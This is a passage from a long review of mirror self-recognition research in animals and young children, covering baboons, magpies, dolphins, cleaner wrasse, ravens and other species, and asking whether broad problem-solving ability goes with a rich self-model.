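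Some apes also use mirrors without prompting. The primatologist Frans de Waal writes in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019) that chimpanzees use his sunglasses as a mirror, opening their mouths wide and feeling their teeth while they watch the reflection. An orangutan at a German zoo piled lettuce leaves on her head while looking in a mirror. Bonobos have also shown evidence of self-recognition, while gorillas have produced mixed results.

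Nearly all of this evidence comes from captive animals. A group of wild chimpanzees had access to a large mirror for three years and showed no sign of recognising themselves. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025) cite that result in *Wild recognition* as a reason to test more wild primates, and they devised a way to do so without catching them. They fixed mirrors near the places where wild chacma baboons in Namibia came to drink and used a laser pointer to put a moving dot of light on the animals.

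The baboons touched the dot in 64 percent of 123 tests when it fell on a hand or foot, so they were clearly interested in it. In 135 tests with 51 baboons looking into a mirror, they touched a dot on the cheek or ear only once. They also touched it once in 103 tests without a mirror. The baboons did seem to understand something about reflections. When a more dominant baboon appeared in the mirror, they startled, then looked over their shoulders to check.

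This is one of the more informative failures in the literature because the study had a large sample and controlled for interest in the dot. However, the researchers did not check how visible the dot was in the mirror, and in half the mirror tests the baboon had previously spent at most about 15 minutes looking at mirrors.

### Magpies, elephants, dolphins and belugas

Prior and colleagues tested five magpies. They stuck a small coloured paper mark on the black feathers of the throat, where the bird could see it only in a mirror. For comparison they used a black mark, which felt the same but hardly showed, and a dull plate in place of the mirror. They tested each bird twice with each of the four combinations of mark and surface.

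Two birds, Gerti and Goldie, scratched or pecked at the mark significantly more often when it was coloured and the mirror was there. On most of these trials they got the mark off within minutes and then stopped. None of the five birds pecked at the mark in the mirror. A third bird, Schatzi, went for the mark twice, too rarely to count as a pass. Harvey spent his early sessions displaying to the mirror with small objects in his beak, as if courting, and later attacked it.

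Only two of the five magpies, Gerti and Goldie, passed the test, which is little evidence for a claim about the species, and a second team that repeated the experiment in 2020 found no evidence of self-recognition. Gerti and Goldie may have been unusual birds, something about the second experiment may have discouraged its birds from responding, or the first result may have been a fluke.

The evidence for elephants is even thinner. One Asian elephant passed the mirror test in 2006. A 1989 study had found no self-recognition in the species, although the elephants it tested could use a mirror to find hidden food.

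Because dolphins cannot touch a mark, researchers have judged whether a marked dolphin turns the marked part of its body towards the mirror. *Precocious development of self-awareness in dolphins* (2018) followed two young animals, Bayley and Foster, and reports that Bayley looked at herself in this way at seven months. Critics including Gallup and the psychologist James Anderson objected that such studies lacked suitable controls and that observers had to guess what a dolphin's movements meant.

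Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, avoided most of the guessing by putting dye around both eyes of four dolphins. In some sessions one eye got yellow dye and the other transparent dye, so both sides felt alike but only one looked different. They measured how long each eye faced the mirror. Three dolphins spent significantly more time at the mirror when they wore yellow. The three males habitually swam anticlockwise, which turned their right eyes to the mirror, but this pattern reversed when the yellow dye was around the left eye. The fourth dolphin, Darwin, hardly used the mirror but turned the marked eye towards the underside of the water surface, which also reflects.

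A dolphin might behave in the same way if it took its reflection for a stranger with an interesting yellow patch. Loth and colleagues therefore checked whether dolphins looked longer at a real companion marked with yellow dye, and found that they did not. They could run this control at only one of the two zoos, but the design still provides stronger evidence than a judgement about posture.

The newest evidence, for beluga whales, is weaker. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, analysed video that one of them had filmed at the New York Aquarium in 2001. Only two of the four belugas, Natasha and her daughter Maris, took much interest in the mirror. They bit bubbles and rolled in front of it, and Maris later brought a rope toy to it. Trainers then marked the two whales with black lipstick, using clear lip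 gloss or a water-filled marker as a control.

Natasha passed one of the 13 tests that the researchers could analyse, and Maris passed none of 15. In the test that Natasha passed, the mark was behind her right ear. She turned that area towards the mirror for 85 percent of her time there, compared with 35 percent before the marking, and never did so after a colourless mark. However, she had preferred to look at the mirror with her right eye in earlier sessions, and one success in 28 attempts is hard to distinguish from chance. Mildener and colleagues point out that some chimpanzees also lose interest after their first mark test, which could explain failures after a pass but not Natasha's two failures before hers.

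### The cleaner wrasse

A cleaner wrasse may have up to 3,000 interactions a day with the fish it cleans. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), the first report that the species passes, explains the choice of species. The fish are good at spotting small coloured dots on skin and are motivated to respond to them. Because they normally bite parasites, a wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish should bite the mirror, which would count as a failure.

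To give fish the mirror test, researchers inject a small spot of coloured plastic under the skin of the throat, which a fish cannot reach but can scrape against a rock. In the first experiments, the fish scraped their throats when they had a coloured mark and a mirror, but not when the mark was invisible or there was no mirror.

De Waal was not convinced. Many fish scrape themselves against objects, and he thought a wrasse might do so after mistaking its reflection for another fish with a parasite. He also suspected that the injection hurt or itched. The fish with invisible marks showed that the feeling alone does not cause scraping, but feeling something while seeing a mark still might. Monkeys seem to need that combination to connect a reflection with their own bodies, so he placed the wrasse at the level of monkeys, below apes.

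Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) replied with new fish in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. All 14 fish that received a brown mark scraped their throats, and only when a mirror was present. Across this study and a later one, 37 of 38 fish with brown marks scraped. Ten other fish ignored blue and green marks of the same size and material in the same place. Those marks should have itched as much as the brown ones, so an itch combined with a visible spot cannot explain the scraping. But the colour results do not answer de Waal's other worry. If anything, they strengthen it, because the fish responded only to marks that looked like a parasite.

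*Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (2023) describes experiments in which ten fish all passed the usual mark test. The researchers then replaced the mirror with still photographs, and the fish attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When shown composites, they attacked a stranger's face on their own body but not their own face on a stranger's body.

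Familiarity could explain that much, since a fish may tolerate any face it has seen often. The last photograph test is harder to explain away. The researchers showed unmarked fish photographs with a brown spot painted on the throat. Only fish that already had experience with a mirror scraped their own throats, and they did so when the picture was of themselves but not when it was of a stranger. They had no mark to feel, and a still picture does not move with the viewer. A wrasse that scraped whenever it saw a parasite on another fish would also have scraped when it saw the stranger's picture.

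Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, tested whether cleaner wrasse that recognize themselves in a mirror also learn their body size. Wrasse of different sizes form a hierarchy in which larger fish usually win fights. The researchers showed 15 fish photographs of strangers that were 10 percent larger than they were, the same size or 10 percent smaller. At first the fish threatened all three alike. After eight of them had lived with a mirror for a week, those eight threatened the larger and equal-sized strangers less than the smaller ones, while the seven fish without a mirror remained as aggressive as before. These eight fish also swam back and forth between the mirror and the photograph, most often when the stranger was larger. A partition kept them from seeing both at once, so they must have remembered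 size information from one while looking at the other.

This experiment is the clearest sign that wrasse use what they see in a mirror to guide decisions about themselves, which is what a self-model is for. Kobayashi and colleagues go further and suggest that the fish have intentions and goals that they can attend to, but a stored estimate of their own size would be enough to explain the result.

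In 2020, Gallup and Anderson argued that only chimpanzees, and to some degree orangutans, had provided conclusive evidence of self-recognition. They argued that studies of other species, including the fish, lacked the controls to exclude simpler explanations. For example, the fish may have learned the response by association during days in front of the mirror.

In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror, then uncovered one and filmed their behaviour. Seven fish attacked their reflection, for between half a minute and half an hour. All nine then began contingency testing, in which they approached the mirror, leaned towards it and watched it as they swam away. Six scraped their throats within two hours, each after its contingency testing had ended. A seventh scraped later, and two never did.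 Sogawa and colleagues argue that learning by association could not work so fast, and that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw the mirror.

The timing counts against slow training, but it does not show that the fish had a rich sense of self. A fish that tracks its own movements could discover within half an hour that the reflection copies them, which requires a bodily self-model and quick learning. This experiment also had no group with invisible marks, though earlier ones did. Since Kohda took part in all the wrasse studies, a successful replication by an independent laboratory would add more than another experiment by the same group.

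### What a pass shows

The psychologist Robert Mitchell has argued that to pass the mark test, an animal must understand how things in a mirror correspond to things outside it, and be able to match the movements it feels itself making to the movements it sees. An animal with both abilities can work out that the spot in the mirror is on its own head. Passing is therefore good evidence of a bodily self-model that the animal can connect with something it sees, but poor evidence of a reflective self-model.

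The photograph tests support a stronger conclusion about wrasse than the mark test supports about most other species. Wrasse cannot recognise themselves in a still picture by matching movements, so they must store what they look like and treat the stored image as relevant to their own bodies. Kohda and colleagues count this as private self-awareness, but a stored face is not a reflective self-model, and they agree that self-recognition does not demonstrate theory of mind.

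A pass can mean even less when it results from training. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons in the separate parts of the mark test until the birds appeared to pass, although a second team could not repeat the result. More recently, researchers held macaques in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces and rewarded them for touching the spot. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched a dye mark that they could see only in a mirror, which de Waal compares to teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare.

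The comparison is a little unfair to the macaques because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, the trained monkeys later used the mirror in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as grooming under their chins and inspecting their genitals. Training may have taught them a useful fact about mirrors, which they then applied for their own purposes.

Macaques can also come to examine themselves in mirrors without training if they have a strong enough reason to look. Rajala and colleagues noticed that two of their rhesus monkeys, which had surgical implants on their heads for brain recordings, were using mirrors to groom around the implants. Both monkeys failed the mark test. The researchers then filmed five monkeys with implants, first giving each a mirror and, for comparison, the same mirror covered in black plastic. The monkeys touched the implant area and other parts they could not see directly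 almost ten times as often when the mirror was uncovered. They also angled the mirror, twisted into awkward positions to see their genitals, and almost never threatened the reflection after the first session.

Monkeys in the same laboratory without implants did not do this. Rajala and colleagues suggest that the implant worked as a "super mark" that gave the monkeys a reason to look at themselves. De Waal replies that the monkeys could also feel the implant, so they needed touch as well as sight, whereas apes need only sight. Both can be right, since the monkeys connected the reflection with their own bodies but needed more help than chimpanzees do. The monkeys with implants had failed the standard mark test, so that test had not detected this ability.

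### What a failure shows

An animal that recognises itself may still fail the mirror test for several reasons, one of which is that it may not look at its reflection. Gorillas generally avoid gazing at one another's faces, and they may avoid their own reflections for the same reason. Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed the test. Kohda and colleagues think she did so because she had not learned to avoid looking at faces.

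An animal may fail the mirror test because it sees the mark but does not care about it. A spot of dye has no consequences for a chimpanzee, and the blue and green marks meant nothing to the wrasse. Kohda and colleagues conclude that researchers should repeat the test in most species with marks that matter to the animal. Researchers have partly tried this once, by putting a dot of chocolate cream on marmosets, which love it. The marmosets still failed, and some tried to lick the chocolate off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues also suspect that any animal that uses a mirror as a tool has already recognised itself. The marmosets are a difficulty for this view, because they failed the test but could use a mirror to reach hidden food. Kohda and colleagues concede that an animal may have one ability without the other.

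An animal may also fail the mirror test because it relies on another sense. Dogs take little interest in mirrors but a great deal in smells, so a visual test may be weak evidence of whether a dog represents itself.

How much a failure shows therefore depends on how many of these explanations the experimenters have excluded. Ahmad and colleagues excluded indifference to the mark in their baboons, and baboons do look into mirrors. It is reasonable to conclude that wild baboons do not readily recognise themselves, though the implanted macaques suggest that another monkey species can do so when given a better reason to look. If a study shows only that a handful of animals ignored a spot of paint, it supports almost no conclusion about their species. Even a well-controlled failure is evidence only about whether an animal recognises its image, and a baboon that fails can still have an accurate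 model of its own weight and reach.

Kohda and colleagues add that it would be irrational to credit one magpie with a sense of self and deny it to another because it ignored a sticker. They put the usual pass rate among apes, elephants and magpies at 30 to 40 percent, and think that curiosity or sensitivity explains much of the variation between individuals. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to refute the claim that a species recognises itself, since a defender can attribute any failure to lack of interest.

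### Tests without mirrors

Some researchers have looked for self-representation without using reflections. In a body-as-obstacle test, the animal can solve a problem only by noticing that its own body is in the way. For example, an animal standing on a mat cannot hand the mat over until it steps off. De Waal cites a 2017 study in which elephants succeeded at a new task of this kind. In a related test, animals choose an opening they can fit through. Human infants, dogs, crows and snakes have taken part in versions of it, as have the bumblebees that turned sideways at narrow slots.

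These tests measure the bodily self-model directly and do not depend on an animal's interest in its appearance. Kobayashi and colleagues object that none of them has shown an animal examining itself, for instance by checking its own size after failing to get through a hole. This limits what the tests can show about self-awareness, but they are arguably better than a mirror for testing whether an animal uses information about its body to solve problems.

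Scent tests adapt the mark test for animals that rely mainly on smell. In 2017 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz let dogs sniff their own urine, their own urine with another odour added, and the added odour alone. The dogs spent longest sniffing their own altered urine. Dogs that know their own scent and notice when it has changed would probably do this, but a dog might also investigate a change in any very familiar smell. Wolves may behave similarly.

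Other tests concern an animal's control of its own actions. Macaques can tell a cursor they are moving from one that moves by itself, and chimpanzees have found hidden food by watching their own hands on closed-circuit television. De Waal wants researchers to combine many such tests, because every animal needs some information about itself, as when a monkey has to know whether a branch will bear its weight before it lands.

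### When self-recognition evolved

Researchers have proposed four evolutionary histories to explain these results. In Gallup's, self-awareness arose once, in an ancestor of the great apes. This fits the contrast between apes and monkeys, but it can be true only if every positive result from dolphins, magpies, elephants and fish is wrong, and the dolphin and wrasse experiments have become hard to dismiss.

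De Waal favors the view that self-awareness evolved gradually, in layers, and that species differ by degree. His best evidence comes from animals that fail the mark test but don't treat their reflection as a stranger. Brown capuchin monkeys seeing a mirror for the first time were friendly toward their reflection. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with it as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. Kohda and colleagues object that gradualists have no explanation for why a few scattered species rank highest, or why a small fish should rank above most mammals. De Waal would reply that the fish does not rank that high, but he wrote before the photograph tests.

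On a third account, self-recognition evolved separately in apes, elephants, dolphins and the crow family, all of which have large brains and were thought to understand others to some degree. Prior and colleagues favoured independent evolution for magpies because birds and mammals last had a common ancestor nearly 300 million years ago. Cleaner wrasse don't fit the pattern of large brains, since theirs are average in size for a fish. Their social life is demanding, however, with harems, a strict hierarchy and clients that they sometimes cheat by eating mucus instead of parasites. Orangutans, by contrast, have large brains but live rather solitary lives. Kohda and colleagues suggest that either a complex brain or a complex social life might be enough, but regard this as a guess.

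Sogawa and colleagues propose that vertebrates inherited self-recognition from a fish that lived before the ancestors of land animals split from those of most modern fish, about 450 million years ago. Cichlids, guppies, sticklebacks and several other fish can recognise individual faces. This supports the proposal, because it means that much of what a fish needs to learn its own face is common among fish. But paper wasps, which are not vertebrates, also recognise faces, so species can share an ability without inheriting it from a common ancestor. The proposal also rests heavily on a single species of fish, and it implies that most of the species that have failed the mark test did so for reasons other than a lack of self-recognition.

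How closely self-recognition should track intelligence depends on which of these histories is right. If self-recognition arose once, in apes, then the animals that have it are among the most versatile problem-solvers alive. If most vertebrates have it, then so do many animals with narrow abilities, and it should be only weakly related to intelligence.

Experiments on more fish species could help decide between an ancient origin and separate ones. Kobayashi and colleagues' size test needs no mark and should work for any fish whose rank depends on its size. If distantly related fish with simple social lives also learn their own size from a mirror, an ancient origin becomes more likely. If only cleaner wrasse and a few other highly social species do, separate origins would be the better explanation.

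## Whether the most capable animals represent themselves most richly

Testing whether intelligence and self-representation go together requires measuring both, and intelligence is about as hard to measure as self-recognition. Researchers can compare individuals within a species to see whether the best problem-solvers have the richest self-models, or they can compare whole species.

### Whether animals have a g factor

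The g factor is the obvious measure of ability for comparisons within a species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues put 56 mice through five learning tasks, including finding their way in a pool of water and telling smells apart. One shared factor accounted for 38 percent of the differences in their scores. Another group later found a weaker shared factor in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys.

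Scores on different tests can rise and fall together for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A fearful mouse may panic in the pool and freeze in the smell test, and so do badly at both. In 2007 Matzel's group gave mice a drug that changes how they react to stress, and it altered how much they explored but not their general learning ability. This suggests that the shared factor is more than boldness. Burkart and colleagues still want further tests before anyone treats such a factor as general intelligence, especially in primates.

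The factor also seems to be weaker in animals than in people. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of about 0.19. If every standardised test depends on g to the same degree λ, then λ² is both the correlation between any two tests and the share of the variation in each test's scores that g accounts for. On that assumption, g accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in animals, compared with 40 to 50 percent in humans. A mouse's scores on mazes would therefore only weakly predict its scores on smell tests.

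Tamarins also give some reason to doubt that a g factor depends on self-recognition. In 1995 Marc Hauser reported that they passed a version of the mark test, but his group could not repeat the result in 2001. A species can apparently have some shared factor without recognising itself in a mirror. This is weak evidence about breadth, however, since g may not track it.

### One set of tests for apes, monkeys, ravens and parrots

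The best evidence on breadth comes from a set of tests designed to compare chimpanzees and orangutans with two-and-a-half-year-old children. Pika and colleagues adapted the tests for ravens, which chose by pecking or pointing with their beaks. The team tested eight birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, although one bird stopped cooperating in the second round.

In one task, the experimenter shook an empty cup, which made no sound, and lifted a second cup without shaking it. A raven that understood why the first cup was silent would choose the second. In other tasks, the ravens had to pull in food on an intact strip of cloth rather than a torn one, keep track of a cup on a turning tray, or work out which of two covered piles was larger after the experimenter added to one. The social tasks included following a person's gaze and inferring which cup a person was trying to open.

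The ravens did about as well at four months as at sixteen. They were best with quantities and worst with space. Chimpanzees and orangutans clearly beat them on the spatial tasks and did slightly better on the causal and communicative ones, but the ravens matched them on quantities and on inferring what a person was trying to do. The poor spatial scores are odd for birds that hide food and retrieve it, and Pika and colleagues suspect that the ravens treated the experimenter as a rival for the food. The social scores also need some caution, because the battery classes gaze following as theory of mind, while Pika and colleagues regard it as only a precursor.

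Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons also scored much like the great apes on this battery, and chimpanzees beat the macaques only on spatial understanding and tool use. Apes, monkeys and ravens therefore differ little on these tests but a good deal in mirror self-recognition. Some apes recognise themselves without help, while macaques and wild baboons generally do not. If mirror self-recognition were closely tied to breadth of ability, the monkeys should have done much worse than the apes on the battery.

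Four species of parrot performed at chance on all six groups of tasks in the same battery, which would rank them as the least capable animals in the comparison, but parrots do far better in other experiments. Pika and colleagues point out that the two people who tested the ravens had also hand-raised them. The parrots faced ten experimenters who had not raised them, along with four unfamiliar assistants. A failure on an ability test, like a failure on the mirror test, may result more from how the animal was tested than from what it can do.

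### Ravens and their relatives at the mirror

Vanhooland and colleagues tested six azure-winged magpies as well as their ten ravens, and compared both with carrion crows that had been through a similar procedure. They trained the birds to let a person brush them, so that they would accept a dab of food colouring without being caught or stressed. No raven, magpie or crow touched the hidden mark. When the ravens and magpies could see a mark directly, they went for it after about half a minute on average.

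The ravens may still have noticed something unusual, because they stayed longer at the mirror when they had a coloured mark on the head or throat than when they had a colourless one. Vanhooland and colleagues could not tell whether the reflection failed to match a raven's idea of its own appearance or its idea of what ravens look like. The ravens also preened and scratched more in front of the mirror, but birds do this under stress as well.

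Vanhooland and colleagues list thirteen mark tests on members of the crow family, including their own. In total, the tests covered 98 birds of nine species, and seven of the birds passed.

| Species | Passes in each experiment |
|---|---|
| Magpie | 2 of 5, then 0 of 8 |
| House crow | 4 of 6, then 0 of 5 |
| Clark's nutcracker | 1 of 10 |
| Raven | 0 of 10 |
| Carrion crow | 0 of 12 and 0 of 7 |
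| Hooded crow | 0 of 6 |
| Azure-winged magpie | 0 of 7 and 0 of 6 |
| Jackdaw | 0 of 9 |
| California scrub jay | 0 of 7 |

All seven passes came from experiments in which researchers stuck something to the birds' feathers. None of the 42 birds marked with dye, chalk or powder passed. *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* (Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez, 2014) offers a reason. Its nine jackdaws were very interested in the mirror, but they removed stickers from their throats about as often in front of a piece of cardboard, so they could probably feel the stickers.

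Touch cannot explain everything, because the two magpies that passed mostly ignored black stickers, which should have felt the same as coloured ones. The jackdaws' stickers were also much heavier, at about 2.4 milligrams compared with a reported 16 micrograms for the magpies', though Soler and colleagues find the magpie figure surprisingly low. But when Soler's group later repeated the magpie experiment, the birds did most of their scratching in front of a plain board. In groups of five or six birds, a few scratches prompted by touch could easily look like a pass.

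Cognitive ability does not predict well which species pass the mark test. California scrub jays remember where and when they hid food, and they store it according to what they will need later, yet none of the seven tested touched the mark. In *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, Parishar, Mohapatra and Iyengar (2021) expected zebra finches to fail because these songbirds do not use tools or show other advanced skills. Two of their six finches preened near the mark while facing the mirror, and none of their five house crows did. Parishar and colleagues could not rule out ordinary grooming in the finches, so this is not evidence that finches recognise themselves, but the cleverer birds did no better.

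### Toolmakers and parrots

New Caledonian crows make tools in the wild, and one captive crow made tools to suit the problem she faced. After learning to drop pieces of card into a machine for a reward, these crows can also tear new pieces of about the right size from memory. Ten wild-caught New Caledonian crows used a mirror to find hidden food but never to inspect themselves. That study did not include a mark test, so the crows did not fail one.

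Finding food with a mirror would suggest that the crows understood how reflections correspond to real locations. African grey parrots have also done it. But Parishar and colleagues cite work on pigeons suggesting that birds in such experiments may see the food directly at the edge of their wide field of view.

The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes some impressive abilities. An African grey named Griffin learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew and sometimes waited up to 15 minutes for a cup with one more token. He seldom waited when the larger number was available at once. Goffin's cockatoos can copy a remembered colour or length in cardboard, although none managed an L shape.

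The same birds can do badly when a task depends on understanding why something works. Macaws learned to push a food container along a table without losing it in a trap. When researchers changed the table so that the trap became the only way to get the food, only one of eighteen birds solved it. Keas, which are New Zealand parrots, learned to drop stones into a tube of water to raise the level and bring food within reach, but they could not tell which tubes would leak before the water rose high enough. Some of these failures may be due to the apparatus, but they make it hard to say how broad a parrot's intelligence is. Researchers have found no evidence that keas or Goffin's cockatoos recognise themselves in mirrors.

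### Octopuses and bees

Octopuses learn mazes and open jars, and some carry coconut shell halves to shelter in later. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had a very simple nervous system, so octopuses evolved these abilities separately. About two thirds of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, which raises the question of how fully its brain represents its body.

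In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could guide one arm through a maze to a goal that they had to find by sight. This is good evidence of a bodily self-model, because the octopus has to combine what it sees with information about its arm. An octopus's suckers also do not normally grip its own skin, which looks like self-knowledge but has a simpler explanation. In 2014 Nir Nesher and colleagues found that even severed arms avoid octopus skin, because a chemical in the skin stops the suckers from attaching. The arms can therefore distinguish octopus skin from rock without any representation in the brain. No experiment has clearly shown an octopus recognising itself in a mirror.

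A honeybee has just under a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly past a coloured sign at the entrance to a maze and then choose the arm with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with new striped patterns, the bees still chose the matching arm, so they had learned something like "choose the same". In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to move a small ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that watched a trained bee fetch the farthest ball often used a nearer one on their own turn, so they did not simply copy her.

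These experiments show that learning a general rule takes very few neurons. They don't show that bees are generally intelligent, because bees face a narrow range of problems and nobody has found them solving very different ones. Bumblebees also take their own wingspan into account at narrow gaps, so a tiny brain can support some flexible learning and store some information about the body. Researchers have reported that ants pass the mark test, but other scientists doubt this.

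### Chimpanzees that notice when someone copies them

Comparing individuals of one species avoids having to design a test that is fair to both a parrot and an ape. Pope, Russell and Hopkins did this with 49 chimpanzees in *The association between imitation recognition and socio-communicative competencies in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2015). In some of the three-minute trials, an experimenter copied everything the chimpanzee did. In others, she responded with a different action, worked through a fixed routine or did nothing.

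Many chimpanzees seemed to test whether the experimenter was really copying them. One pulled, hit and kicked the wire mesh, did a handstand and spun round, watching the experimenter throughout. Chimpanzees behaved this way more often when someone was copying them than in any other condition.

The same chimpanzees had already done eight physical and four social tasks from the battery that the ravens took. The 25 that produced varied sequences like this in at least two of three sessions did better on the social tasks than the other 24, but no better on the physical ones. They were better at showing a person where food was, understanding a person's cues, and choosing a gesture or a sound according to where the person was looking, but no better at following a gaze. Two other signs of noticing imitation, repeating one action and holding an odd pose, did not predict the overall social score, although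 chimpanzees that often repeated actions did better on the same three tasks.

To notice that someone is copying it, an animal has to match the movements it feels itself making to the movements it sees. Robert Mitchell thinks the mark test requires this ability and one other. Pope and colleagues remark that a mirror is the most precise imitator of all, but they did not give these chimpanzees one, so the link with self-recognition is only a suggestion. The other chimpanzee study, which Vanhooland and colleagues cite, did use mirrors and also found an advantage in social tasks.

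If a richer self-model made chimpanzees better at solving problems in general, the ones that noticed imitation should also have done better with cups, quantities and tools. The result fits a narrower connection between self-recognition and dealing with others, as Gallup would expect. A simpler explanation is that some chimpanzees are more interested in people. An animal that likes interacting with an experimenter will play more when she copies it and try harder to communicate with her. Pope and colleagues mention a gene variant that may make male chimpanzees more sociable, and acknowledge that they cannot say whether noticing imitation improves social skill or the other way round.

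### The species side by side

In the table, each entry ends with a judgement of how strong the evidence for it is.

| Animal | Breadth of problem solving | Mark test | Other signs of a self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Broad, physical and social (strong) | Some pass, many do not (strong) | Notice imitation; watch their hands on a screen to find food (moderate) |
| Macaques and baboons | Close to apes on one battery (moderate) | Fail without special help (strong for macaques, moderate for baboons) | Macaques know which cursor they control (moderate) |
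| Raven | Close to apes except on space (moderate) | No passes in ten birds (moderate) | Stay longer at the mirror when marked (weak) |
| New Caledonian crow | Excellent with tools (strong); otherwise uncertain | No clear test | Use mirrors to find food (weak) |
| Parrots | Good at waiting, copying and choosing, poor with traps (moderate) | No evidence of recognition in two species (moderate) | Use mirrors to find food (weak) |
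| Octopus | Flexible, but not tested on a broad battery (weak) | No clear pass (weak) | Guide an arm by sight (moderate) |
| Honeybee and bumblebee | Learn general rules within a narrow life (strong) | No reliable test | Allow for their wingspan (strong), perhaps without a body model |
| Cleaner wrasse | Skilled with clients and rivals; little tested elsewhere (weak) | Pass if the mark resembles a parasite (moderate) | Compare rivals with their own size (moderate) |

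The mark test column does not follow the breadth column. The column of other signs allows little comparison, because researchers have used different tests on each animal and have rarely looked for the same ability twice. An empty or weak entry usually reflects a lack of proper testing.

### What ravens count against

Ravens are the best case against the claim that broad ability requires self-recognition in a mirror. They do well on varied problems but failed the mirror test, even though they looked at the mirror and cared about marks they could see without it. Someone who accepts the claim has to say that ravens are less capable than they seem, or that they recognise themselves and the test did not detect it.

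Both replies have some force. The battery tests ravens on small puzzles set by a person, which doesn't show that they can solve almost any kind of problem. The mark test could also have missed self-recognition in ravens, as it would have in cleaner wrasse if researchers had used only blue marks. But the ravens reacted to marks they could see, so indifference is a poor explanation for their result. Macaques and baboons strengthen the case against the claim, because a defender would need a different explanation for them.

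But most of the ravens that took the test battery were not given the mirror test. Both lists include a female called Aramis, hatched in 2014, who may be the same raven. A proper dissociation requires both findings in the same animal, so the raven results are strong evidence about the species but weak evidence about any individual bird.

The ravens are much weaker evidence against the other versions of the necessity view. A raven that lands on a swaying branch may well have a good bodily self-model, and the mirror results do not suggest otherwise or show that it lacks a reflective one. Ravens can plan for the future, which may or may not involve representing themselves in it. A scrub jay that remembers where and when it hid a worm may remember hiding it, or may only know that there is a worm under the log.

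The crow family and the monkeys pose a problem for the by-product view if a self-model has to include one's own face. But a general learner might have little reason to learn its own appearance, because most wild animals rarely see themselves clearly. Its weight, reach and speed affect almost everything it does, so if the by-product view is right, we should expect it to learn those features.

### What a decisive comparison would look like

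A better study would give the same individual animals a broad set of problems and separate tests for each grade of self-model. The problems would have to suit the species, include some new to the animals, and give similar results when repeated. The self-model tests might measure whether an animal can judge which gaps it fits through, recognise its own image, sense when it does not know an answer and remember what it did. Researchers would also need to measure each animal's boldness and interest in people, which can raise scores on almost any test.

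They would need far more animals than most studies have used. To have four chances in five of detecting a true correlation r at the usual level of significance, a study needs roughly

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

animals, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a standard transformation of correlations. A strong correlation of 0.5 needs 29 animals, one of 0.3 needs 85, and one of 0.2 needs 194. Seven ravens would reliably reveal only a correlation of about 0.89 or more, which is higher than anyone should expect. With 49 chimpanzees the limit is about 0.39, so a modest link between noticing imitation and physical problem-solving could have escaped Pope and colleagues.

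Shared ancestry also complicates comparisons between species. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans may all recognise themselves because they inherited the ability from one ancestor, in which case they provide one piece of evidence, not three. Pairs of close relatives that differ in self-recognition would be more useful, if researchers could confirm that the difference is real. Magpies and house crows looked like good candidates until other laboratories failed to replicate their passes on the mirror test.

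Even a strong correlation would not show what causes what, so researchers would also need experiments. They might raise one group of young ravens with a constant supply of different puzzles and another with a single puzzle, then test how accurately each group judges its own reach, strength and memory. The by-product view predicts that the varied group will have better self-models, just as the robots that practised several tasks developed the larger stable core. To test whether better self-models help, the researchers could change the birds' bodies, for example by adding a small harmless weight, and see whether the birds with better self-models adjust faster on unfamiliar problems.

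## How much children can do before they recognise themselves

All children fail the mark test at first and most later pass it, so researchers can study the same child before and after self-recognition. In Western countries, children usually pass between 18 and 24 months. By then they have learned a great deal. This is a problem for the necessity view if their abilities are already broad and they have no reflective self-model before they pass.

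### From birth to five years

The ages below are approximate, and children vary widely.

| Age | Abilities | Signs of self-representation |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Turn towards a touch on the cheek | Turn more often to another person's finger than to their own hand |
| 2 to 3 months | Learn that kicking moves a mobile tied to the foot | Suck differently when a sound follows their own sucking |
| 4 to 6 months | Reach for objects; expect hidden objects to go on existing; see one object as setting another in motion | Reach less when their wrists are weighted; tell live video of their own legs from other video |
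| 8 to 12 months | Pick out patterns in a stream of syllables; search for hidden toys; pull a cloth to get a toy; say first words | Tell live video of themselves from a recording |
| 18 to 24 months | Combine words; pretend; copy the use of a simple tool | Recognise themselves in a mirror; step off a mat they need to move; begin to use "me" and "mine" |
| 2½ to 3 years | Work out which blocks set off a machine | Use pronouns normally; form the earliest memories that adults keep |
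| 4 to 5 years | Understand that other people can have false beliefs | Recognise themselves in video from a few minutes ago; tell stories about their own past |

Infants learn about sounds, objects and causes long before they pass the mirror mark test. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of made-up speech without pauses. The only clue to where one "word" ended was how reliably each syllable followed the one before, yet the infants could afterwards tell the words from other strings of the same syllables.

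They also learn that things continue to exist when out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget dated this to about eight months. The University of Nottingham's *The beginnings of self-awareness* reports that Renée Baillargeon's later experiments put it as early as five months. The infants in her experiments only had to look, whereas Piaget's had to search, which may explain some of the difference.

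### What infants know about their bodies

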